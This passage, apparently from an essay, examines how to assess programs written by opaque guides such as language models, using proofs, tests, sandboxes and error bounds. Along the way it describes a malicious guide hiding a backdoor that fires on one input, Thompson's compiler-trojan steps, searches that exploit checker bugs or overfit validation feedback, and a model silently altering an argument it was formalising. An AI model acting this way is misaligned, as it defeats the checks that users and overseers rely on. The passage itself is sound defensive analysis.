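After the fifth example, neither of the guide's two preferred thresholds fits all the examples. The guide gives the ten remaining programs equal probability, so chance or the software's tie-breaking rule picks one. The choice is still arbitrary, but the guide no longer determines it. An assessor therefore needs both the remaining choice, which measures how much the specification leaves open, and the entropy, which shows how strongly the guide favors some programs over others.

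Both numbers also leave out how much two programs differ. Thresholds of 50 and 51 give different orders at one level, and thresholds of 50 and 75 give different orders at 25 levels, but each pair counts as two behaviors. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) proposes measures that also account for how far apart the behaviors are.

### Estimating the remaining choice from samples

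Nobody can list the passing set of a realistic language. Nor can any algorithm decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave alike, so researchers compare programs on a finite set of inputs. An assessor can estimate the remaining choice as follows:

1. Sample many programs and keep those that pass the checker.
2. Run each one on the same fresh inputs, chosen from those that the specification doesn't cover.
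3. Record every output, and treat a crash as an output labeled with its type of error.
4. Put programs with identical records into one group, and count the groups.

If every program is deterministic, programs in different groups always behave differently, so the count can easily be too low but can't be too high.

The estimate can be too low if the chosen inputs miss differences between programs. Suppose the assessor samples all 40 pump programs but runs them only at every multiple of 10 from 10 to 90. Of these levels, the programs disagree only at 50, 60 and 70, and they fall into four groups, so the estimate is 2 bits instead of 5.3. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) reduces this problem with a method that repeatedly picks two programs from the largest group, generates a test meant to tell them apart, and runs that test on all the programs.

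The other cause is the source of the samples. If they come from the guide, the assessor will mostly see the programs that the guide rates highly, although the aim was to find out what else passes. For the original 40 pump programs, with every level tested, these are the expected numbers of groups:

| Passing programs sampled | Groups found, sampling from the guide | Groups found, sampling evenly |
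|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 36.8 |
| 1,000 | 36.3 | 40.0 |

A hundred samples from the guide reveal about a quarter of the behaviors. Sampling does worse in larger languages, because a guide can give a passing program a probability so small that no practical number of samples would include it.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often this happens with language models. They sampled programs from three 2025 models, using standard benchmark tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. If a model responded to a vague description with varied programs, a user could detect the vagueness by counting the groups of programs that behave alike. On the altered tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, all ten samples behaved identically in 50% to 73% of cases, depending on the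 model and the kind of alteration. In 23% to 55% of cases, all ten had the same wrong behavior.

Even some of the original descriptions have this defect. One asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the benchmark's tests expect the largest whole number. The description supports both readings, but someone who looked only at the model's samples would see only the first.

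More samples help, up to a point. If k samples all behave alike, Richter and Papadakis calculate how confident one can be that the next sample will too. To be 95% confident that the chance of a different behavior is at most 1%, one needs

k = log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

which rounds up to 299 samples. But the guarantee concerns what the model is likely to produce, and says nothing about how many other programs would pass. A guide that gave t = 75 a probability of 99.9% would return it 300 times in a row about 74% of the time, and the other 39 thresholds would still satisfy the examples.

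Several methods use agreement between samples as a sign that a program is correct. The method in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) returns a program from the largest group of agreeing samples if that group contains a large enough share of all the samples, and otherwise returns nothing. With many samples and a required share of one half, it would return a pump program with the unsafe threshold of 75. Entropy has the same weakness because, as *Functional Entropy* (2026) points out, it is zero whenever all the samples fall into one group, whether or not the code is correct.

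The samples should therefore come from a source other than the guide being assessed. If the language is small, the assessor can draw programs evenly from its grammar. If a language model writes the programs, the assessor can add samples from other models, as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) does, and count the groups in the combined collection. Models trained on similar data may all omit the same reading, so the count is still a lower bound.

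### Code that passes its tests and is wrong

Studies of coding agents suggest that many passing programs are unacceptable, so it matters how much choice the specification leaves to the guide. These agents are language models that repair real software. Several studies have used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. An agent submits a change to the code, called a patch, and developer-written tests act as the checker.

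Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model try to write tests that gave different results for the agent's patch and the developers' fix. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches.

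A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct, so they inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. One of these was supposed to stop a geometry library from rejecting ordinary points as imaginary in a certain mode. The patch switched off the check in that mode, so the library also accepted points that really were imaginary. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

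In *SWE-ABS*, a larger study, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found more errors by trying harder to expose them. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. They used a language model to write wrong patches that still passed the original tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. In one task, Django has to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they failed to convert other kinds of value.

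The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' own solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the final figures. With the 53 tasks excluded, the tests still rejected 1,683 patches, about 15%.

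Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, ran a similar check on training tasks, with patches from a much smaller model. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed that it changed behavior that the developers' fix left alone. By this rule, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong. For another 37.3%, the two models did not both judge the patch correct, but no script settled whether it was wrong. Wrong patches occurred at every level of difficulty, and 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch had at least one.

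The rule may be less strict than it sounds. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong, without knowing the verdict, and one agreed with it in 10 cases and the other in 12. At those rates, the confirmed share would be 17% to 21%. The true total could also be higher, because the rule can't detect a patch that only partly fixes the reported problem.

The three studies estimate that between a tenth and a quarter of passing patches are wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a passing patch as "a hypothesis about correctness". The figures can't be converted into bits, because each study examined only the patches its agents wrote. But they show that the passing set often contains unwanted programs and that guides often find them.

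Tests can also exclude the right program, so adding more of them is not a complete remedy. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. For example, one test relied on a private function that the problem report never mentioned. A specification can thus leave many behaviors open and still rule out the one the user wants.

### A readable rule can still be an arbitrary choice

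Many models can fit the same data about equally well, and statisticians call the collection of such models a Rashomon set. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied what happens when these models disagree about individual people. They used linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, so the disagreement doesn't come from hidden complexity.

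Their smallest example has 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. The correct answer is yes for the 50 cases that have exactly one of the features, but no linear classifier can express that rule. The best linear classifiers correspond to four readable rules: say yes to cases with at least one feature, only the first, only the second, or anything but both. Each rule is right on 75 cases. Any two rules disagree on 50 cases, and on each case one of the four disagrees with the other three.

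Marx and colleagues define two measures of such disagreement. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share that would change if a single competing model replaced the current one. On a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, they allowed competitors to be up to 1% less accurate than the best classifier. Ambiguity was 44%, so the prediction for almost half the people in the data depended on which of the similarly accurate models the developer had picked. Discrepancy was over 17%.

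For the pump, with the original four examples and a threshold of 75, at least one other passing program gives a different order at each of the 39 levels from 41 to 79. The passing program that differs most has t = 41, which changes the order at 34 of those levels. An operator may find these numbers easier to use than 5.3 bits, because they show the levels at which the pump's behavior depends on an arbitrary choice.

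Until recently, it was hard to measure the whole collection even for simple models. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds almost all of the near-best small decision trees for a dataset, using far less time and memory than earlier methods. These trees are chains of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. An assessor could use such a collection to check how often the predictions of a system's chosen tree differ from those of the other near-best trees.

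A loan applicant might be able to read the rule behind a refusal and still object that another equally accurate rule would have approved the loan. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, cite earlier researchers who called this a "crisis of justifiability". The critics' objection to opaque guides is partly an example of this problem. It can't be only about neural networks, though, because a search that always returns the lowest passing threshold gives the pump t = 41 for no better reason, although everyone can see how arbitrary that reason is.

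### Asking about inputs on which programs disagree

The most direct way to reduce the remaining choice is to ask the user what should happen on an input where passing programs give different outputs. For the original 40 pump programs, a good question is whether the pump should be on at level 60. Programs with thresholds from 61 to 80 output ON and those with thresholds from 41 to 60 output OFF, so either answer removes 20 programs and reduces the choice by exactly one bit. If every question splits the remaining programs as evenly as possible, six questions are always enough to identify one threshold. Asking about level 20 would remove nothing, because all 40 programs give the same output there. Asking about level 42 would remove only two programs if the answer were ON.

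*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) justifies this strategy mathematically. Informally, the most informative question is the one whose answer the system is least able to predict. The method estimates this by sampling programs that fit the examples and checking how their outputs vary.

In *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a tool called SmartLabel on 112 tasks, most of which involve recognizing objects or digits in pictures. Because the recognition networks make mistakes, the tool keeps any program that could be right under a plausible reading of the pictures. After two examples, about 1,514 programs per task remained. SmartLabel then chose each question so that even the least helpful answer would rule out as many programs as possible. It found the intended program in 98% of runs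 and needed 4.9 questions on average, compared with 93.9 when questions were picked at random.

They also tried choosing questions by the expected number of programs removed, using the recognition networks' own probabilities, which took 7.9 questions. They attribute this to the networks sometimes being confident and wrong, which made unhelpful questions look promising. An assessor who chooses questions to check a guide has the same reason not to rely on the guide's probabilities.

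SmartLabel stops when the remaining programs agree on a fixed collection of inputs, and they may still differ on others. Socrates, the tool in *Choose, Don't Label*, reasons about whole classes of input instead, and turns the differences into multiple-choice questions. For Alice's photos, it describes an imaginary picture with three people and asks which of them should stay unblurred:

- Alice, who is blonde and smiling
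- a person who is smiling but not blonde
- a person who is blonde but not smiling

Each answer matches a different set of programs. With a simulated user who always answered correctly, Socrates ended with the intended program in every task, while earlier tools that compared programs on fixed inputs did so in 76% to 86% of tasks.

Users make mistakes, and a wrong answer can permanently remove the intended program. In a study with 18 computer science students, Barnaby and colleagues found that participants answered 88.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 64.1% of questions that asked them to supply the output for a given input. If errors were independent, the chance of answering four questions correctly would be about 61% with multiple choice and 17% without it. A tool that asks users for examples should therefore let them revisit earlier answers.

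Questions can only separate programs that the system has already found. The experiments with SmartLabel and Socrates started from large collections of fitting programs, and the collection for Socrates always included the intended program. When a tool generates its questions from the guide's own samples, the intended program may not be among them. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool, with GPT-4.1-mini writing the programs and a second language model, which had access to the intended behavior, playing the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, clarifying questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original, clearer descriptions. Across their altered benchmarks, the tool returned a wrong program without asking any questions on between 11% and 50% of tasks, because all the samples agreed.

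The questions can stop before only one behavior remains. If the operator is content with any threshold from 61 to 70, leaving the last 3.3 bits of choice to the guide does no harm in a single tank, although a consistent bias toward one end of the range could still matter across thousands of tanks. The operator does need to know that the pump is off at level 70 and above, and a proof can establish that whichever of the ten thresholds the system returns.

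## Checking the program: guarantees that do not depend on the guide

The strongest reply to the critics is that it doesn't matter how a system found a program if someone can check the program independently.

### Finding a result and justifying it

The philosopher Eamon Duede made this argument in 2023 about deep learning in science. He relied on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where researchers look for promising ideas, and the context of justification, where they give reasons to believe them. In his view, a network's opacity does no harm in discovery as long as the justification doesn't depend on the network.

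One of his examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a link between certain geometric and algebraic properties of knots, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic property from the geometric ones. Its predictions were right about 78% of the time, which suggested the link was real, and further analysis showed that three of the geometric inputs mattered most. The mathematicians guessed a formula, found counterexamples, revised the formula and proved a theorem. The proof doesn't refer to the network, and its validity doesn't depend on how they found the formula.

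His other example involves no proof. A network forecast the locations of earthquake aftershocks much better than the existing theory did, scoring 0.85 against 0.583, where guessing scores 0.5. Researchers then found three known physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in its forecasts, and these suggested how to improve the theory. The improved theory has to be justified by its agreement with basic physics and by its own predictions.

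Duede's argument has two conditions. The network's output must serve as a lead, not as the finding itself, and the finding needs support from another source that meets the field's usual standards. A good record on test data is enough to make a lead worth following, but he thinks it usually isn't enough to justify a finding. He also concedes that opacity is a problem when people act on the output directly, as in medical diagnosis. If a doctor can't explain why the model gave one answer rather than another, it is reasonable to doubt that the decision is justified.

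Duede doesn't discuss program synthesis, but his argument extends to it if the guide supplies the lead and the checker supplies the justification. Whether the argument succeeds depends on which claim needs justifying. Running the pump program with t = 75 justifies the claim that it satisfies the four examples. But only the guide's preference supports the claim that 75 is the right threshold, so Duede's concession applies to that claim and the critics are right about it. An assessor therefore has to ask what supports each claim about the program.

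### Proof of a formal requirement

A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. For example, the safety requirement says the pump must be OFF at level 70 or above, and the program turns the pump on below level t and off otherwise. If t is 70 or less, the pump is off at every level from 70 up, as required. If t is 71 or more, the pump is on at level 70, which is a counterexample. The checker therefore accepts every threshold up to 70 and rejects t = 75, even though the guide ranked it first.

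The guarantee does not depend on the guide because the argument uses only the program's text and the meaning of "below". Even if an adversarial guide proposed t = 75 repeatedly, the checker would reject it every time.

The operator still has to trust that the checker is correct, that the installed controller does what the program's text says, and that the requirement is the right one. Here the requirement concerns only the gauge's readings. If the gauge sticks at 60, a controller with a threshold of 65 will keep pumping into a full tank without violating the theorem.

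Samplawski and Cobb (2026) used such a check with language models as the guide in *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*. They wanted to connect a pulse oximeter, which measures pulse and blood oxygen, to the network of devices in a mobile care vehicle. The oximeter reports readings in its own format, but the network uses a standard medical one. Four GPT models took turns writing translators, and a theorem prover called PVS tried to prove that every valid input produces an output in the required format. A translator scored 1 if the proof succeeded and 0 if it didn't.

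Across ten runs, an average of 37.4% of the translators passed, and the first success in a run cost about 18 cents. GPT-5 wrote more than half of the successful translators, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote about 4%. A weaker model finds fewer passing programs, but each one that passes has the same guarantee.

That guarantee covers only the format. The blood oxygen field must contain a number, but the published format sets no limits on it. A translator that copied the patient's pulse into that field would satisfy the theorem. The device can also report an oxygen value of 127, apparently as a code for a missing reading, and a translator could pass it on as 127% oxygen saturation.

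All ten runs nevertheless ended with essentially the same translation. Samplawski and Cobb infer that the requirement allows only one valid mapping, but it would also allow the mistaken ones above. At least part of the agreement probably arose because the models all interpreted the field names correctly. The users probably got a sensible translator, though not because of the proof.

A proof is also less independent of the guide if the guide writes the requirement. In *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a description in ordinary language into a C program and a formal specification. The verification tool Frama-C then tries to prove that the two match. In one version, the model writes the program first and can see it while writing the specification. At best, the system produced provably matching pairs for 90.36% of tasks. That figure doesn't measure how many of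 the specifications said what the description meant. A model that misunderstood the pump's safety limit could write a controller with t = 75 and a specification requiring OFF at 75 or above, and the proof would still succeed. To rule this out, someone has to write the requirement independently or at least read it carefully. The requirement is often much shorter than the program, which makes this easier.

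### A clean case: the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The clearest recent example of a result that doesn't depend on its opaque source comes from theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0 that is the same for all algorithms. Many proofs that other problems are hard assume this hypothesis.

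On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted it. The model found an algorithm whose running time, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, is

2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows more slowly than cn for any fixed c, so no such constant exists. OpenAI published the result with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Anthropic released a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had found. It also has a Lean version. By 28 October, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another simplification.

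Nobody had to understand why either model produced its algorithm. Lean checks the steps, and mathematicians can read the shorter proofs themselves. This meets both of Duede's conditions.

Someone still had to check that the Lean statement expresses the intended result. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it does, with a somewhat weaker bound on the running time that still refutes ETH. He also calculated that the algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every assignment until the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The proof therefore doesn't provide a faster 3-SAT solver for practical use.

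OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found separate proofs, and either one is enough to refute the hypothesis, so the theorem is true whichever proof a model finds. In program synthesis, it usually matters which program the model finds, because programs that satisfy the same requirement can still behave differently.

Language models also tend to supply an explanation in ordinary language, and a formal proof doesn't certify that explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the proof. A reader who saw only that the proof had passed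 might conclude that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one estimate in the written paper needs four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't say that the written proof is wrong, but they object to people treating the code as evidence for the written argument as well.

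Bill Gasarch raises a related worry in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026): someone may encode a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different one. *FaithSieve* (2026), a method for evaluating mathematical proofs, addresses this risk by requiring the formal statement to match the original claim as well as pass Lean. The same caution applies to programs. If a guide returns a verified controller with an explanatory comment, the operator should rely on the theorem and treat the comment as unverified.

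### Type and memory safety

Some guarantees are weaker but apply to almost any program, because nobody has to write a requirement for the particular task. Type safety means that a program never applies an operation to the wrong kind of data, such as dividing a number by text. Memory safety means that it never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. Violations of memory safety can let an attacker take over a machine.

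A language can provide these guarantees by design. Every program in the pump language compares one number with another and returns ON or OFF, so the guide can't write one that does anything else. In larger languages, a type checker examines each program before it runs and rejects those that break the rules. The user must trust the type checker, the compiler and any outside code that the program calls, but not the guide, because the rules apply to every program, whoever wrote it.

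Languages such as C don't enforce memory safety, so someone has to prove it for each program, which until recently took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where automated tests feed data into the libraries. They show that, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of a processor design called RISC-V, so they hold on a real machine only as far as it behaves like the model.

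In this work the opaque model wrote the proofs, but the guarantees still do not depend on it, because a proof checker applies the same rules whether a proof comes from a language model or a person. If the model writes a bad proof, the checker rejects it, so the user loses time but does not get a false guarantee.

None of this prevents logic bugs, where a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The pump program with t = 75, for example, never crashes or touches memory it shouldn't, but it overfills the tank.

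### The compiler and the other trusted tools

Anthropic's proofs concern compiled code, the instructions that the processor carries out, and not the source code that programmers read. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why the difference matters in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and Thompson described how to hide an attack in one:

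1. Change the compiler so that when it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that when it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it adds both of these changes.
3. Compile this altered compiler, install it, and delete the changes from the source code.

After the third step, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean, so reading it will not reveal the attack. But the installed compiler still adds the secret password to every login program it compiles, and it inserts the attack into every compiler it builds.

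The argument applies fully to anyone who defends program synthesis by saying that its output is readable. An operator may read "ON if the level is below 65" in the source code of a controller whose machine code uses 75. A proof about the source code likewise covers the installed controller only if the compiler is sound.

One way to narrow the gap is to prove things about the machine code directly. Besides Anthropic, the security companies Zellic and V12 are working on this for x86, the processor design in most desktop computers and servers. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a machine-checked proof about the behavior of a complete Linux program. One reason he gives for working at this level is that the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Some trust is still unavoidable, because a compiler also built the proof checker and the processor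 may have faults.

Thompson's argument applies equally to a controller that a person wrote by hand, so it gives no special reason to distrust an opaque guide. The trusted tools are also the same for every task and every guide, so many people can examine them over many years, which is impossible for a program that a guide has just written. People can also run the same proof through several independently written checkers.

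An opaque guide makes mistakes in the tools more dangerous in one respect. A search that tries millions of candidates until one passes is also an unintended search for bugs in the checker. A programmer is unlikely to stumble on a rare input that makes the checker accept a false proof, but a search rewarded for every acceptance may well find it. If the guide also wrote parts of the checker or the compiler, those tools would lose the independence from the guide that Duede's argument depends on.

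### Time limits and sandboxes

A system can also limit what a program does while it runs, without proving anything about the program first. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish, but a computer can stop any program after a set time, such as one second. The system can also run the program in a sandbox, an environment that blocks access to files, networks or other resources the program shouldn't use.

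A sandbox's limits apply to whatever program is running, so the guarantee does not depend on the guide. The user does have to trust the operating system and the sandbox software, which must have no gaps that let a program escape. The guarantee is weaker than type or memory safety because the program can still fail, and the sandbox only contains the damage. Samplawski and Cobb note that developers can also prove resource bounds in advance, which avoids interrupting the program but requires a separate proof for each one.

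Stopping a program isn't always safe. If the pump's controller hangs while the pump is on and the system only kills the controller, the pump may keep running. The system also needs a default action. Switching the pump off prevents an overflow but may let the tank run dry. Somebody has to choose between these risks, so even this simple guarantee includes a requirement that can be wrong.

Sandboxes also matter during the search, because a checker that tests candidates by running them runs code that an opaque model wrote. Sandboxing the computer that does the testing doesn't protect the one where the user later installs the chosen program, so each machine needs its own sandbox.

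### Error rates measured on separate examples

For many tasks nobody can write a formal requirement, but people can collect examples with known answers. The system can then estimate how often a program is wrong by running it on examples that were not used to find it.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, built a system around this idea. In their tests, each task has a hidden rule that answers yes or no, for instance whether a 100-digit number is prime. The system gets 200 labeled examples and splits them in half:

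1. It shows 100 training examples to a language model, which writes up to five Python programs.
2. It discards duplicates and programs that fail to run, and runs the rest in a sandbox on the other 100 examples, called the validation set.
3. It returns the program with the fewest mistakes on the validation set. The language model never sees the validation scores.

Singhal and colleagues then tested the returned program on 10,000 further examples. With GPT-5-Thinking as the guide and tools for running code, the system got 100% on 10 of 13 tasks. For prime numbers, it found Miller–Rabin, a standard primality test. When they asked the same model to label the new numbers directly, also with tools, it got 62%, barely better than guessing.

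The system got 96.9% on the CycleCount task and 80.6% on a variant of the prime task that adds 47 to each number first. It failed completely on a task based on SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input, where it got 50.1%. Results also depended heavily on the guide. Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking solved only one of the 13 tasks perfectly, and the smaller model Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved none. A poor guide thus leads to poor programs, but testing on the separate examples reveals them, so nobody has to trust the guide.

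Their Proposition 4.1 makes this precise. Let p be the probability that a program from the guide has a true error rate of at most ε, where the true error rate is the share of all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, on which the program is wrong. Suppose the system tries k programs, where

k ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p),

and tests each of them on m validation examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of the returned program is at most

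ε + 2 · √( ln(4k/δ) / (2m) ).

The guide affects the first condition, because a guide that rarely writes good programs needs more tries. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), five tries are enough only if the guide writes a good program at least 52% of the time. With a million tries, a success rate of about four in a million is enough.

The second term, the validation term, allows for luck on the validation set. It includes a factor of 2 because a bad program may score too well and a good one too badly. Once the search is over, only the first kind of luck matters, so the returned program's true error rate is at most its validation error plus half the validation term, even if the guide never writes a good program. A standard argument gives a tighter bound for a program that makes no validation mistakes. If its true error rate were above e, it would pass all m validation examples with probability below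 (1 − e)^m, so with k candidates one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most about ln(k/0.05)/m.

| Programs tried (k) | Validation examples (m) | Validation term | Half of it | Error bound if the program made no validation mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17% |

The first row matches the experiments. Its validation term of 0.35 is close to useless when guessing is wrong only half the time, so the strong evidence for those programs comes from the 10,000 further examples. In the last row, going from five candidates to a million less than doubles the validation term, because the number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. An opaque guide can therefore propose a vast number of programs, and 10,000 good examples will still show whether the chosen program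 is accurate.

The user has to trust that the labels are correct, that the examples resemble the inputs the program will receive, and that no information about the validation set reached the guide.

### Where the error bound fails

The proposition requires the guide to write its programs using only the training examples. AlphaEvolve and similar systems break this condition by design, since they put the scores of earlier programs into the next prompt. If those scores come from the validation set, the guide can fit its programs to the peculiarities of that set.

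Validation scores can be badly misleading if the guide receives them as feedback. Suppose the true answers follow no pattern that the guide can detect, and it submits 1,000 programs that each give fixed but arbitrary yes-or-no answers. On new inputs, each program is right half the time. On 100 validation examples, their scores vary by chance, typically by four or five points either side of 50. After receiving the scores, the guide reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50 and submits one last program that takes a majority vote of all 1,000. That program will get about 99 of the 100 validation examples right. Someone who applied the bound to 1,001 candidates, ignoring the feedback, would conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 25%, when it is still 50%.

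This happens in any search that repeatedly keeps the programs that score well on the same examples, even if no language model intends it. The remedy is to set aside a final batch of examples that neither the guide nor the developers use until the search is over. The final test involves only one program, so the number of earlier candidates no longer matters. If the program makes no mistakes on 10,000 such examples, its error rate is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence. If it fails and the developers resume the search, they need a new batch for the next final test.

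The bound also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the examples. Suppose the operator records the tank's levels during a dry summer, when they never rise above 45. Thresholds of 50 and 75 give the same orders on every recorded reading, and both score perfectly if the pump should have been on throughout. When the levels rise in the autumn, the two controllers behave differently. Singhal and colleagues studied a change of this kind by giving the system examples of length 10 and testing its programs on inputs of up to length 100. On some tasks the programs stayed perfectly accurate, because they expressed a rule that works at any length. That is encouraging evidence about those programs, but the proposition doesn't guarantee accuracy on the longer inputs.

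The third weakness is that testing can miss rare failures. If a fault affects 1 input in 10,000, the probability that 10,000 random tests all miss it is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or 37%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 30,000 tests. A controller that makes one decision per second would hit this fault about nine times a day.

An average error rate also treats all mistakes alike, so a program can have an excellent score and one disastrous fault. The Miller–Rabin test has a mild version of this problem. If the program always uses the same set of trial numbers, some composite numbers will pass as prime. Random testing will practically never find one, but an attacker can construct one. A malicious guide could create a more serious fault by writing Python that misbehaves only on one particular 20-digit number. Skalse conceded that a user must be able to detect this kind of hidden backdoor,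 but even a billion random tests would almost certainly miss it.

The pump example shows how testing differs from proof. Suppose 1 in 10,000 readings of the tank level is from 70 to 74, and none is higher. The program t = 75 then has an error rate of 0.01% with respect to the safety requirement. It has a 37% chance of passing a test on 10,000 random readings, but an attempt to prove that it meets the requirement will always fail, however rare those levels are.

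### Safety questions that have no formal checker

Each of these guarantees depends on something a checker can evaluate, whether a formal requirement, a type rule, a limit or a set of correct answers. Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, accept that when a language model proposes something and a formal tool checks it, the argument for correctness is independent of the model. They point out that this works only because a formal check exists, and that many important questions about program safety don't have one. These include whether another company's component is safe to use, whether a newly announced vulnerability affects the installed version, and whether the program respects an unwritten convention.

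In their invented example, a program that handles money transfers passes each incoming request to two outside components whose source code is unavailable. One reads the request and the other checks its digital signature. According to its documentation, the second component checks signatures over a declared set of fields, but not whether the fields have the right form or belong to the request. The program then uses the amount and the recipient without checking them. Judging whether this is safe requires documentation, security notices and knowledge of how the components behave together, so no prover can settle it from the code alone.

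Mitchell and Wang propose splitting such a question into small claims and using a language model to search for evidence on each one. Their system, which they have not yet built or tested, would separately record the strength of the evidence for and against each claim, and recheck related claims when something changes. A person could audit this record. But trust in the program would then rest partly on how the language model selects evidence and rates its strength. That puts an opaque model back in the context of justification, where Duede concedes that opacity matters.

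In the pump example, the program that reads the gauge may come from a manufacturer that doesn't publish its source code, and it might sometimes return an old reading. The limit of 70 may come from an engineer's estimate of how fast the tank fills after a storm. A prover can show that the controller obeys the limit for every reading it receives, but someone who knows the tank has to decide whether to trust the readings and the limit.

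## Testing whether the guide's choices change for reasons unrelated to the task

Suppose a company uses one synthesizer for water tanks in many towns, and each request mentions the town's name. The name has no bearing on how a pump should work, but the guide might usually propose t = 50 for Ashford and t = 75 for Benton, and both programs pass the four examples. An engineer in Benton who reads "pump ON if the water level is below 75" can fully understand the program without knowing that Ashford got a different one.

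When the guide is a language model, the same failure could give most customers sound code and a few customers less secure code. To detect this, an assessor has to run the guide many times and compare what different customers get, because reading any one program won't reveal the difference.

### Paired prompts

The basic test compares two prompts that are identical except for one detail that shouldn't matter. *The Language of Security* (2026) uses a version of it, removing one grammatical part at a time from security-related programming requests to see which parts affect the security of the code. A full test goes like this:

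1. Choose tasks like those the system will handle in use. For each, write a neutral prompt and variants that add one irrelevant detail, such as a town or a type of customer.
2. Include several harmless variants, such as a football club, to see how much the code changes with any change of wording.
3. Run every prompt many times with the same settings.
4. Remove the detail from the code, including its comments and variable names, and score the code's security without knowing which prompt produced it.
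5. Compare the scores task by task, and correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Repeat the test on new tasks for any difference that survives.

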